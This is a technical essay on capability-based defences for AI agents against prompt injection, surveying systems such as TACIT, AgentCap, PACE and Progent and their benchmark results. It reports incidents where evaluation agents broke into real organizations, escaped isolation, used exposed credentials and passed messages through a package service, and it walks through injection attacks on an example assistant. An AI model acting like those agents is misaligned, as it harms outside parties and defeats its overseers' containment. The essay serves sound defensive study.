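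If the attempt had succeeded, it would have fitted Karp's definition of a confused deputy, since the tester had named a dashboard that he had no right to open. A confused deputy doesn't require an attacker, and Hardy's user may have meant no harm either. The more basic fault was *excess authority*, meaning that a program can do more than its job requires. An assistant that only files requests doesn't need to reach the system that grants them. Vuppala would have a separate service grant the requests, and limit the assistant to submitting one request for one dashboard after the user confirms it. It then wouldn't matter whether a deadline, a planted document or the model's own reasoning had prompted the attempt.

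Excess authority also contributed to more serious incidents at two AI companies in 2026. Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and agents at each reached real systems outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs reviewed, models broke into the systems of three organizations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. In four runs, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company.

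For much of the time, these models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, but they weren't confused deputies, because no outsider had chosen the target. The name was ambiguous, and a reference to one particular test machine would have removed the ambiguity. But a reference alone wouldn't have been enough while the machines were online. In another run, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others. None of the three incidents could have happened without internet access.

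Recognizing that a target was real didn't reliably stop the models either. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that it had reached a real company. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

Mistaken belief is a weaker explanation for what happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks, and nobody had told them to go there. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". The agents also used credentials that other people had left exposed online, and these worked for anyone who had the text.

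Several agents were supposed to work separately, but they could all write to a service that stored software packages, and they used it to exchange messages. In Miller's terms, the service connected them even though nobody had introduced them.

The same service was a confused deputy. It had internet access so that it could download packages, and the agents, which had no internet access of their own, exploited a flaw to make it send requests to addresses they chose. The agents were in the position of Hardy's user, and the package service was in the position of his compiler. Restricting the service to a fixed list of package sources would have made it far less useful to them. That restriction wouldn't have contained them on its own, because they also found flaws in the software that enforced other limits, and at one point gained administrator rights over the package service.

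## 2025 and 2026: building agents that hold only references

The agents at Anthropic and OpenAI reached systems that their tests did not require. In an object-capability design, they would have started with references only to the test machines. Language models make this design awkward because they read and write only text. A program in E or KeyKOS can use a protected reference without seeing it as data, but everything in a model's context is data. Other software therefore has to hold the reference, and the model has to use text to select it.

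### Secret strings and handles

That text could be a secret string, like a web-key or one of E's Swiss numbers. Ruth's assistant might have this address in its context, and anyone who has the address can pay the print shop from her account:

`https://bank.example/pay/h7Qv2mXc9TzKw4`

Nobody can use the string without knowing it, but the model can read it and so can copy it into an email, a summary or a note for a later session. A planted request to list all the links in the conversation might be enough to reveal it. An attacker could then use the string from another computer until someone cancelled it.

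In the April 2026 discussion of file names that Karp started, Matt Rice raised a related doubt about giving secret strings to an AI. Such strings are hard for people to read, so designers usually put an interface with meaningful names in front of them. Rice wrote that, for an AI, "It isn't clear to me that this trick actually works". Karp replied that he hadn't been thinking of language models in particular and hoped his proposal would suit any kind of capability. Rice didn't elaborate, but one plausible reason for his doubt is that a model would have to copy the string itself, whereas a person can just click on the name.

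Handles keep the meaningful name but leave out the secret. The model writes `pay_printer`, and the dispatcher looks up that label in a private table made for the session, much as the supervisor looked up an index in a C-list. A leaked label grants no authority outside that session.

A stranger can guess a handle like `pay_printer` more easily than a secret string, and if he mentions it in his message, the model might use it. Random labels would make guessing harder, but he could still describe the payment he wants, as he did with the landlord's reminder.

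Some proposals for agents use tokens and still leave the choice of object to a string. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes that agents request a token for each task and include its identifier in every call. Its example call looks roughly like this:

```
read_file(path = "/reports/2025-Q1/summary.txt",
          capability = "cap_7f3a9b")
```

Semgrep defines a capability as a token that both designates a resource and authorizes its use, but here the path designates the report. The server checks that the token covers the path, and this token covers every report in the folder. A planted instruction can't make the agent read anything outside that folder, but it can still control which report the agent reads. If the agent held a handle for one report instead, the call would need no path.

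### Ruth's assistant with handles

Ruth's original assistant had a payment tool that accepted any account number and an email tool that accepted any address. Suppose trusted software now gives it three references instead:

```
make_payment(account, payee, ceiling):
    spent = 0
    object payment:
        on pay(cents):
            if cents is not a whole number above 0:  fail
            if spent + cents > ceiling:  fail
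            spent = spent + cents
            account.transfer(payee, cents)
    return payment

table = {
    "inbox":          make_reader(mailbox),
    "pay_printer":    make_payment(bank_account, print_shop, 40000),
    "reply_landlord": make_reply(mail_server, lease_thread)
}
```

All three are facets. `inbox` can fetch messages but can't delete them or mark them as read. `pay_printer` can send money only to the print shop, up to a total of $400. Its first test also rejects NaN, the value that got past ScopeGate's prototype. `reply_landlord` adds a message to the thread about the lease and has no field for a recipient. To pay a bill of $180, the model writes `pay_printer` and the number 18000. It can't supply an account number because the operation takes only an amount.

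Now the stranger sends one message that tries everything:

| What he asks for | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|
| a payment to his account | nothing, because no reference leads to his account |
| copies of Ruth's contracts at his address | nothing, because no reference leads to his address |
| the landlord's reminder marked as read | nothing, because `inbox` has no such operation |
| a payment of $400 to the print shop | pay it, although the bill is for $180 |
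| a reply telling the landlord that Ruth is moving out | send it |
| a summary that leaves out the reminder | write it, because this needs no tool |

The first three requests fail even if the stranger controls every word the model writes. The others fail only if the model doesn't follow his instructions. An overpayment to a regular supplier is fairly easy to recover, but Ruth could lose her premises if the landlord receives a false notice. She could limit the landlord reference further, so that it only saves a draft for her to send.

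The reply reference is also risky in combination with `inbox`, because the stranger could get the assistant to paste private mail into the message to the landlord. The risk would be greater if the application created a reply reference for every incoming email, since the stranger's own email would then produce one that leads to him. He could ask for Ruth's contracts in the reply, and the assistant could send them without writing his address.

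### Files

An agent that works with files usually names them by path. Suppose it may use only the folder `/data`, and the tool checks the path like this:

```
path = "/data/" + requested
if path starts with "/data/":  open(path)
```

The string `../etc/passwd` still gets through because the full path starts with `/data/`. A programmer can remove the dots before checking, but other problems remain. In Karp's thread, Mike Samuel pointed out that joining an empty folder name to `file.ext` with a slash gives `/file.ext`, which refers to a file at the top of the file system. Jonathan Shapiro added that `/data` might itself be a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location.

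Karp's alternative was the map from names to capabilities, in which `../etc/passwd` has no entry. Richard Gibson objected that rejecting this string takes the same code in both versions, because both have to interpret `..`. Karp answered that his version selects from a set instead of constructing a name. The map compares the whole string with its entries, so no code has to interpret `..`. This answer works if the map holds references to the files themselves. The old problem returns if the map only turns the name back into a path and passes that to an ordinary file system.

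Rice had a different worry, about shared folders. Suppose Alice gives Bob and Carol access to everything in `/data`, and later adds a file meant only for Bob. Carol can now read it too. Karp proposed a separate map for each person. Rice agreed that this would work but doubted that ordinary users would do it, and suggested folder references that cover only the files present when the owner grants access. Agents could easily run into the same problem. If Ruth lets her assistant read a folder of invoices and her bookkeeper later saves the payroll there, the assistant can read the payroll.

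Existing operating systems offer something between a path and a map. A program can open a folder once and keep the descriptor, then ask for files relative to it. Vinícius dos Santos Oliveira described how this works on Linux and FreeBSD, where a program can tell the kernel to refuse any lookup that leads outside the folder. FreeBSD's Capsicum, a set of capability features for Unix programs, goes further:

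1. The program opens `/data` and gets a descriptor for the folder.
2. It limits the descriptor to, say, looking up and reading files. Every descriptor it later obtains through this one has the same limits.
3. It enters *capability mode*, after which it can no longer open files by their full paths.
4. It asks for `foo.txt` relative to the folder's descriptor and receives a descriptor for that file.

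If a trusted launcher takes the first three steps before it starts the agent's file tool, the tool can't reach `/etc/passwd`, whatever string the model writes. Inside the folder, though, the string still determines which file the tool opens.

Shapiro warned that names can cause trouble even in a capability system. A program may change what a name refers to before or during a lookup, so two requests for `foo.txt` can return different files. If Ruth approves `foo.txt` and the agent opens it a minute later, an attacker who can write to the folder may have swapped the file. Opening the file first and passing on its descriptor prevents the swap, because the descriptor still refers to the original file. The descriptor doesn't stop someone from changing that file's contents, a limit Niki Aimable Niyikiza pointed out in the same thread.

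### Agents that write code

Many agents write short programs instead of single tool calls. This partly removes the obstacle, because a running program can hold references even though the model that wrote it can't. When the model writes `report.read()`, the programming language looks up `report` among the variables the program has received, as the language E does. The programming language must also give the program no other way to reach the outside world.

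Ordinary JavaScript doesn't meet this condition, since any library can use global objects such as `fetch`, which makes network requests. Endo, an open-source project, runs JavaScript in *compartments* that restrict this access. A related tool, LavaMoat, works out which powers each outside library seems to need and writes a policy for people to review. Endo then enforces the policy. Conffab's *Hardened JavaScript* describes this restricted form of the language as a way to run strangers' programs with limited access to a user's resources. This approach also suits code written by a model.

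*Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, by the developer kriskowal, outlines an agent built on Endo. The agent would store references under private names, ask the user for more, and show the user each piece of model-written code before running it. If the agent wrote code all day, reviewing it would tire the user for the same reasons as any other approval.

Similarly, a component in WebAssembly, a compact format for programs written in many languages, can call only the functions that its host connects to it. It refers to outside resources such as open files by small integers that index a table the component can't edit, much like Unix file descriptors. Both compartments and components need separate limits to stop a program from looping forever or filling the computer's memory.

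### Checking references before the code runs

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues tested a stricter method in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). In their system, TACIT, agents write programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which references each piece of code may use. This feature, called *capture checking*, is still experimental. TACIT runs a program only if the compiler accepts it.

Suppose an agent has to work with a confidential contract without revealing it. TACIT puts the text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but only a *pure* function, which holds no references to anything outside it:

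```
secret.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
secret.map(text => out.write(text))   // rejected
```

The compiler records that the second function uses `out`, a file, and blocks that function from accessing the contract. The first function's result is also wrapped. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the number, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. For tasks such as summarizing, the agent can send the wrapped text to a separate trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary.

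The compiler also limits how long a reference lasts. A program gets access to a folder only within one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that saves the reference, or a function that uses it, for use after that block. An E programmer would need a revocable forwarder to impose this limit.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small project with a folder of secrets. For each of two models, they ran 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which the user's own request was malicious. When the secrets were wrapped, neither model leaked any. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11 of 131, mostly when the user asked for them directly.

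Odersky and colleagues also tested TACIT on AgentDojo with two models, and only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. In that case, the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation, which the policy allowed. They are generous in describing the share of tasks solved as comparable to CaMeL's. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL did better in all four settings, and in the office workspace it solved 81.4% of tasks against TACIT's 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed, and TACIT was far ahead in travel, at 64.3% against 1.4%.

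Agents that wrote typed programs performed about as well as agents that used ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the customer service tests, models had to correct at most 8% of their programs after the compiler rejected them. In *What's in the Box* (2025), the checking itself took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

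However, TACIT's tools still accept strings. Its airline tool for τ²-bench includes `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`. The compiler can determine whether a program may cancel reservations but not whose reservation the string identifies. A stranger who gets a reservation number of his choice into the program can therefore use the agent as a confused deputy. The airline could instead give the agent an object for the current customer's booking, with a `cancel` operation that needs no number. File access has a similar gap, since TACIT checks at run time whether a path leads outside the permitted folder.

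Odersky and colleagues also exclude some leaks. A program can reveal a bit of a secret by taking longer when the bit is 1, which is one of Lampson's covert channels. If the agent is allowed to start other programs, the compiler can't check what they do.

### Handing work to a second agent

Suppose Ruth's assistant wants a second agent to check the print shop's bill. It asks the dispatcher to create a new table and chooses which references to copy into it, just as a program filled an inferior sphere in 1966. The second agent might get a reader for that one message and nothing else. If it also has to pay the bill, the dispatcher can put another facet in front of `pay_printer`:

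```
limit_payment(payment, ceiling):
    spent = 0
    object smaller:
        on pay(cents):
            if cents is not a whole number above 0:  fail
            if spent + cents > ceiling:  fail
            spent = spent + cents
            payment.pay(cents)
    return smaller
```

The second agent can spend at most $180, and every payment also counts towards the first agent's $400. Writing "use `pay_printer`" in a message to the second agent would give it no permission, because the label has no entry in that agent's table. The agents can therefore exchange text freely without exchanging permissions. The text may still have been written by a stranger, as it was when CaMeL's messaging agent emailed the job applications to an outsider.

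In TACIT, one agent could give another a subset of its references, and the compiler would reject any program from the second agent that used other references. Odersky and colleagues haven't fully tested this.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) deals with agents that change over time by loading new skills, writing their own tools or starting other agents. These changes may expand what an agent can request without expanding what it is allowed to affect. An agent's permissions can't be broader than those of the agent that started it, and a person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. In one evaluation, all 33 tasks succeeded, and unauthorized effects and wrongly refused requests were both 0 out of 119. Zhang doesn't claim that such results apply to agents in general.

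Zhang's capabilities are records that the system keeps for each agent, listing resources and permitted operations. For existing files, the agent still names a path, and the system resolves the path and searches the agent's records for a match. This design stores rights by row in the access matrix, but it keeps the reference (the path) separate from the right (the record).

### AgentCap and DelegateGuard

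Two other systems from 2026 also use "capability" for something the software checks on each call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place two checks between the model and its tools. For a payment, they work as follows:

1. The model writes the call and picks a purpose from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill`.
2. A policy engine checks seven conditions. For example, the agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must not come only from untrusted text.
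3. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for this agent, session, action and resource. In the banking example, it lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.
4. A gateway checks the token and runs the payment.

The model writes the recipient as a string, and the token permits a call that the model has already composed, so the token is closer to an approval than to a reference. The protection against the stranger's invoice comes from the provenance check in step 2, which is similar to CaMeL's.

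Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of planted instructions:

| Test and model | Attacks succeeded, without / with AgentCap | Tasks solved under attack, without / with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 62.2% |
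| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 65.4% |

They ran each test once, with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off. They wrote the policies after reading descriptions of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, but finalized them before running the attacks. A developer with less predictable users would find it harder to write such policies. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only changed what the agent told the user, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policies didn't cover.

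AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which drops by 30% after every refused call. With the default settings, three refusals are enough for an agent to lose all its permissions. This contains an agent that is following a stranger's orders, but a stranger could also shut down Ruth's assistant by sending a message that provokes three refusals.

When an agent passes a token to another agent, the new token must be for the same action and resource, with no more calls or time left than the original. So the first agent can't narrow access from a folder to a single file.

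*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarizes a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a second agent. An attacker has planted a clause in the contract telling the second agent to send the text to an outside web address. Each agent has a *grant* that lists a purpose, the kinds of data it may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may use, and how many more times it may delegate. When the first agent delegates, it can narrow its grant for the second agent but can't add to it. The formatter's grant has only one destination, the reply to the user, so DelegateGuard's monitor refuses to send the text elsewhere. If the user cancels the task, every grant that came from it stops working.

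An agent can't forge the identifier of its grant, but it names the destination separately, and the monitor checks that name against the grant's list. The monitor also checks that the agent using the grant is the one that received it, whereas in an object-capability system possession would be enough. If a grant lists two destinations, a stranger can still try to influence which one the agent names.

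Tran-Truong and colleagues gave two small models 45 tasks with planted instructions. The models attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. This mostly confirms that the monitor follows its rules, because each attempt broke one of them. In a longer test, where the agents could exchange messages and revise their plans, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. In a separate simulation of complete tasks, a plain list of permitted destinations stopped leaks equally well. But the list allowed all ten actions in which an agent sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted place or acted after the user had cancelled the task, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

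All nine leaks went through public comments on software code, where the agent was supposed to post its review. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that doesn't inspect the content of messages can't block such leaks without also blocking harmless comments in the same place, because it can't tell the two apart. The same reasoning applies to a reference such as `reply_landlord`, which accepts any text. In a related test, a filter that inspected outgoing text stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

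DelegateGuard also depends on the first grant, which trusted software creates from the user's request. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to that grant, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

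## 2026: deciding which references an agent gets for a task

References limit an agent only if someone grants the right ones, and an ordinary request often doesn't say which ones those are.

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant, "Sort out my travel for the trade fair." She hasn't said which messages it may read, which hotel it should book or how much it may spend. An email from the fair's organizer names a hotel, but a stranger could also email her about hotels. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing access control can enforce a decision about what an agent may do, but doesn't work out what authority a request justifies.

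*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to carry out whatever is in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs authority to read more mail and to post. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The legitimate need for more authority and the attacker's demand for it both reach the agent as text from the mailbox.

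Least privilege doesn't always determine a single set of permissions either. The assistant could find Ruth's travel dates in her calendar or in her letters to the organizer. Access to either would be enough, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published lists of permissions.

### Who can choose

The choice can come from four places:

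| Source of the grant | Who designates the hotel | What an attacker could influence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed set from the developer | the model, among all the hotels its tool accepts | which of those hotels the model picks | too wide for most tasks, too narrow for a few |
| Ruth's own selection | Ruth | how the options look to her | she has to know what the task needs |
| a model that has read only her request | Ruth, if she named one | nothing, unless she pasted in someone else's text | it can't foresee what the emails will say |
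| widening during the task | the agent proposes one and Ruth approves it | the proposal | she may approve without checking |

A fixed set of references is the easiest to build, and an attacker can't change it. But a general assistant handles many kinds of task, so developers tend to grant it more references than most tasks need. Many agents reach other companies' services through *OAuth*, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. The user approves one or more *scopes*, each permitting a fixed group of operations. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to such services and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its scopes covered 50 operations, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough.

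A scope also doesn't specify which object an operation may act on. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope permits a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, regardless of the details. The model can still choose the account for the transfer by writing a string.

A fixed set of references that is too narrow can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of a strict list of permitted payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with two recent models and 20 attack cases. The share of ordinary tasks solved fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. No attack had succeeded against either model without the list, so the list could not lower the attack success rate.

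With a powerbox, the user grants access to an object by choosing it. Ruth could select the organizer's email and later a hotel, and a stranger's message couldn't add a hotel to the grant by itself. The stranger could still arrange for her to be shown a hotel with a misleading name. She would also have to know what the task involves, which is part of the work she wanted to hand over.

### Deriving the grant from the request

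A model can choose which references to grant after it reads Ruth's request and before it reads her mail. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this approach to coding agents. A model predicts what the task will need before it can read any of the project's files, and ordinary software uses the prediction to cap the agent's authority for the whole task, including any work the agent delegates.

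In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, a grant of this kind accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. A model wrote a policy listing the permitted tool calls, with limits on their arguments. Without later changes, this policy cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and the agent stayed about as useful. *Beyond OAuth* describes PAuth, which derives permission for particular operations, including their arguments, from the request. The paper reports that PAuth allowed every ordinary task and blocked every attacker's call on AgentDojo.

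These results depend on requests that say fairly clearly what the user wants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Models also make mistakes even when instructions are clear. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a list of planned operations and asked for the smallest set of scopes that would cover them. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, found that set about 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models found it 20% to 34% of the time. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually granted too much.

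Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, let a model propose the grant but not decide it. In their example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables and file one report, called an issue, in the software project `org/proj`. Their system, IntentCap, handles the last step like this:

1. Software labels every piece of text by how it arrived: from the user, from workflow instructions, from a tool's description or from a tool's result.
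2. It records the files, destinations and approvals that the user gave in structured fields.
3. A model proposes a *lease*, a short-lived permission to create one issue.
4. A checker, which is ordinary code, confirms that each field of the lease came from the right source. The project's name must come from the user, while the text of the issue may come from the PDFs.
5. If the lease passes, the agent creates the issue and the lease expires.

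If a PDF contains a hidden instruction to file the issue in `attacker/repo`, the checker refuses because that name does not appear in what the user selected. It would also catch a mistake, such as a model taking a table heading for the project's name.

Zheng and colleagues call a lease a capability, but the project is still a string, and the checker traces that string to its source. This applies provenance tracking to the grant, so the user designates the destination. It doesn't prevent false figures in the tables, because those are supposed to come from the PDFs. It would also have trouble with Ruth's hotel, whose name comes from an email, unless she had authorized the assistant to use the hotel named there.

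Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four published benchmarks, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. To test whether the labels mattered, they merged the four kinds of source into one trusted kind. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). This is good evidence that the checker needs the labels. It is weaker evidence of protection in use, because no live attacker tried to manipulate the labelling or the model that proposes leases. Zheng and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks and complete tests with a running agent to future work.

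### PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, did run live agents. Their system also derives permissions from the user's authenticated request, and text from the model can't create or widen one. Just before each tool call, PACE makes two checks:

- **Path check:** could untrusted or secret data reach a harmful effect through this call?
- **Effect check:** does the request authorize what this call would do, to this object, within the budget and time allowed?

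They tested PACE with three models on eight benchmarks, against defences that included CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. PACE had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons, each covering one group of attacks on one model, and tied for lowest in 14. The table gives their results on AgentDojo. Each cell shows the success rate of the strongest group of attacks, followed by the benchmark's usefulness score.

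| | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL does far worse in this table than in other groups' tests, where almost no attacks succeeded. The table counts only the strongest attacks, which may explain some of the gap. PACE's developers also ran the comparison themselves.

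The attacks in these benchmarks were written before PACE existed, so Li and colleagues added a search that kept revising its attacks in response to the defence, with up to 50 attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The model wrote 157 of the calls the attacker wanted, and PACE blocked them all. But every goal in this test lay outside what the user had authorized, so the search couldn't show what an attacker might do within that authority, such as choosing between two permitted hotels.

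Another experiment switched parts of PACE on and off, including the path check, which follows where the data went, and the effect check, which compares a call with what the user asked for. On a selection of AgentDojo cases, either check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero. The path check did this by blocking nearly everything, so usefulness fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. With the effect check alone, usefulness fell only to 64.6%.

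PACE's formal guarantee covers a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, which recovers much of the lost usefulness. Li and colleagues prepared policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark and stopped changing them before the final runs, but a company would have to write its own.

### Widening the grant during the task

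An agent that starts with a small grant can ask for more when it learns more. MiniScope begins with no permissions. The agent submits its plan, and a solver chooses the set of scopes with the lowest total cost, on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned operation:

minimize Σ cost(s) over the chosen scopes s

Zhu and colleagues define cost(s) as the number of operations that scope s permits. Suppose a plan needs to list Ruth's events and look up her free hours. One scope permits listing events and two other operations, a second permits looking up free hours and one other operation, and a third permits both among its 12 operations. The two small scopes total 3 + 2 = 5, so the solver prefers them to the large one at 12. This count gives deleting a message the same weight as listing labels, but a developer can substitute another cost function.

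MiniScope then asks the user to allow the new scopes once, for this session or always, or to refuse them. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The user sees a request for full access to Gmail, to "send and delete messages", and can refuse. But the user expects a request for permission to send, so they have to notice the word "delete", and refusing also stops the reply. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope can't stop a stranger from changing the recipient, because the scope for sending covers every address.

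Progent controls arguments as well as tools. In the example of Alice's email, it works roughly as follows:

1. From the user's request, a model writes a policy that permits one search, for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary on Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes permitting messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
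4. The agent reads the instruction to forward the inbox. If this misleads the model into proposing `send_email`, the change is another expansion, and the user can refuse it.

The model doesn't decide which changes are expansions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P permits. A logic-solving program checks whether

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

and anything that fails this test needs approval. An attacker therefore can't widen the grant silently, but he can still cause the user to receive a request.

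Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. To imitate a careless user, they approved every expansion automatically. On AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 3.9% with Progent and 70.3% without it. The subset test blocks nothing when every expansion is approved, so these figures mostly show how well GPT-4o wrote policies. When a reviewer carefully checked every policy, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but the reviewer followed the researchers' assumptions about a security-conscious user.

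Progent's developers also tested it with AgentVigil, an automated attack program, and with their own attacks on the policy writer, such as an instruction to permit all tools. These raised the success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval. Progent did less well when Li and colleagues tested it on the PASB benchmark, where the strongest attacks succeeded in 62.5% to 80% of cases, compared with 85% to 97.5% without a defence.

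Permissions added during a task also need to be removed when the agent no longer needs them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over a whole task, since an agent may keep a permission after it has finished with it. If Ruth approves a hotel booking and the permission lasts all session, a malicious message the assistant reads an hour later could lead it to use that permission again. A reference that works only once would avoid this.

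### Two rules about combinations

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In June 2025, Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector that could read public reports from anyone, read private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. An attacker could plant an instruction in a public report telling the agent to collect private data and publish it. One connector had all three abilities, so a user who only checked for dangerous pairs of tools would have missed the problem.

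Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last item. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

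Ruth's assistant is an example of where the rules differ. Reading her inbox already exposes it to messages from strangers and gives it private data, so whether each rule allows the setup depends on which other references the assistant holds.

| What it holds besides the inbox | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| email to any address | complete | needs supervision |
| a tool that marks messages as read | incomplete | needs supervision |
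| `pay_printer` and `reply_landlord` | complete only if a thief can read the landlord's thread | needs supervision |
| nothing | incomplete | passes |

The trifecta is about data theft, so it doesn't cover a stranger who gets the landlord's reminder marked as read. Meta's rule does, but it treats a reply to one landlord like an email to anyone, because it counts kinds of authority regardless of which objects they reach. Applied strictly, it would require a person to approve actions that the references had already made fairly safe.

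Even the assistant in the last row can leave the reminder out of its summary. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two properties "Safe", which is too strong. The rule itself is stated only as a way to avoid the most serious consequences. The last row also holds only if the summary is plain text. If the application loads images from web addresses in the summary, those addresses can carry private data out, as Willison notes.

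Both rules are still useful to people who connect ready-made tools and can't redesign them. A company can also build such rules into the permissions it grants. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes limiting each agent's permissions by its role and current task, and prohibiting certain combinations outright.

### Usefulness and approval prompts

People use agents partly because they can't say in advance what a job will require. Narrow grants could remove this benefit, and if the agent asks for every missing permission, its user may learn to approve every request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) accepts that useful agents need authority that can change.

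Giving an agent broad access and trusting it to use only what it needs doesn't look like a good alternative. The same paper cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, where six chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

The measured loss of usefulness varies greatly between designs. On the full benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that PACE reduced usefulness by at most 2.92 percentage points. CaMeL scored between 0% and 3.75% on one of those benchmarks, AgentDyn, where undefended agents scored 63% to 75%. CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data, while PACE evaluates each call as it comes, which probably accounts for part of the difference. PACE's loss was much larger on a selection of AgentDyn cases, where usefulness fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The objection is therefore wrong about narrow grants in general but right about some tasks, probably including open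 requests like Ruth's.

Two papers also give some evidence of how often users would be prompted. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and reported confirmation rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits. For a user making ten requests a day, that would be about two to six prompts a day. A user played by a language model saw a quarter as many prompts as when every operation needed separate permission. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon saw none, but by then the agent had every permission it had asked for.

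The users in these experiments were simulated or followed fixed rules, so the results don't show whether people would read the prompts or whether prompts train people to approve everything. More precise prompts could also be more frequent. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly broad because they feared that requests about each recipient or file would overwhelm people, but that breadth also put sending and deleting under one prompt.

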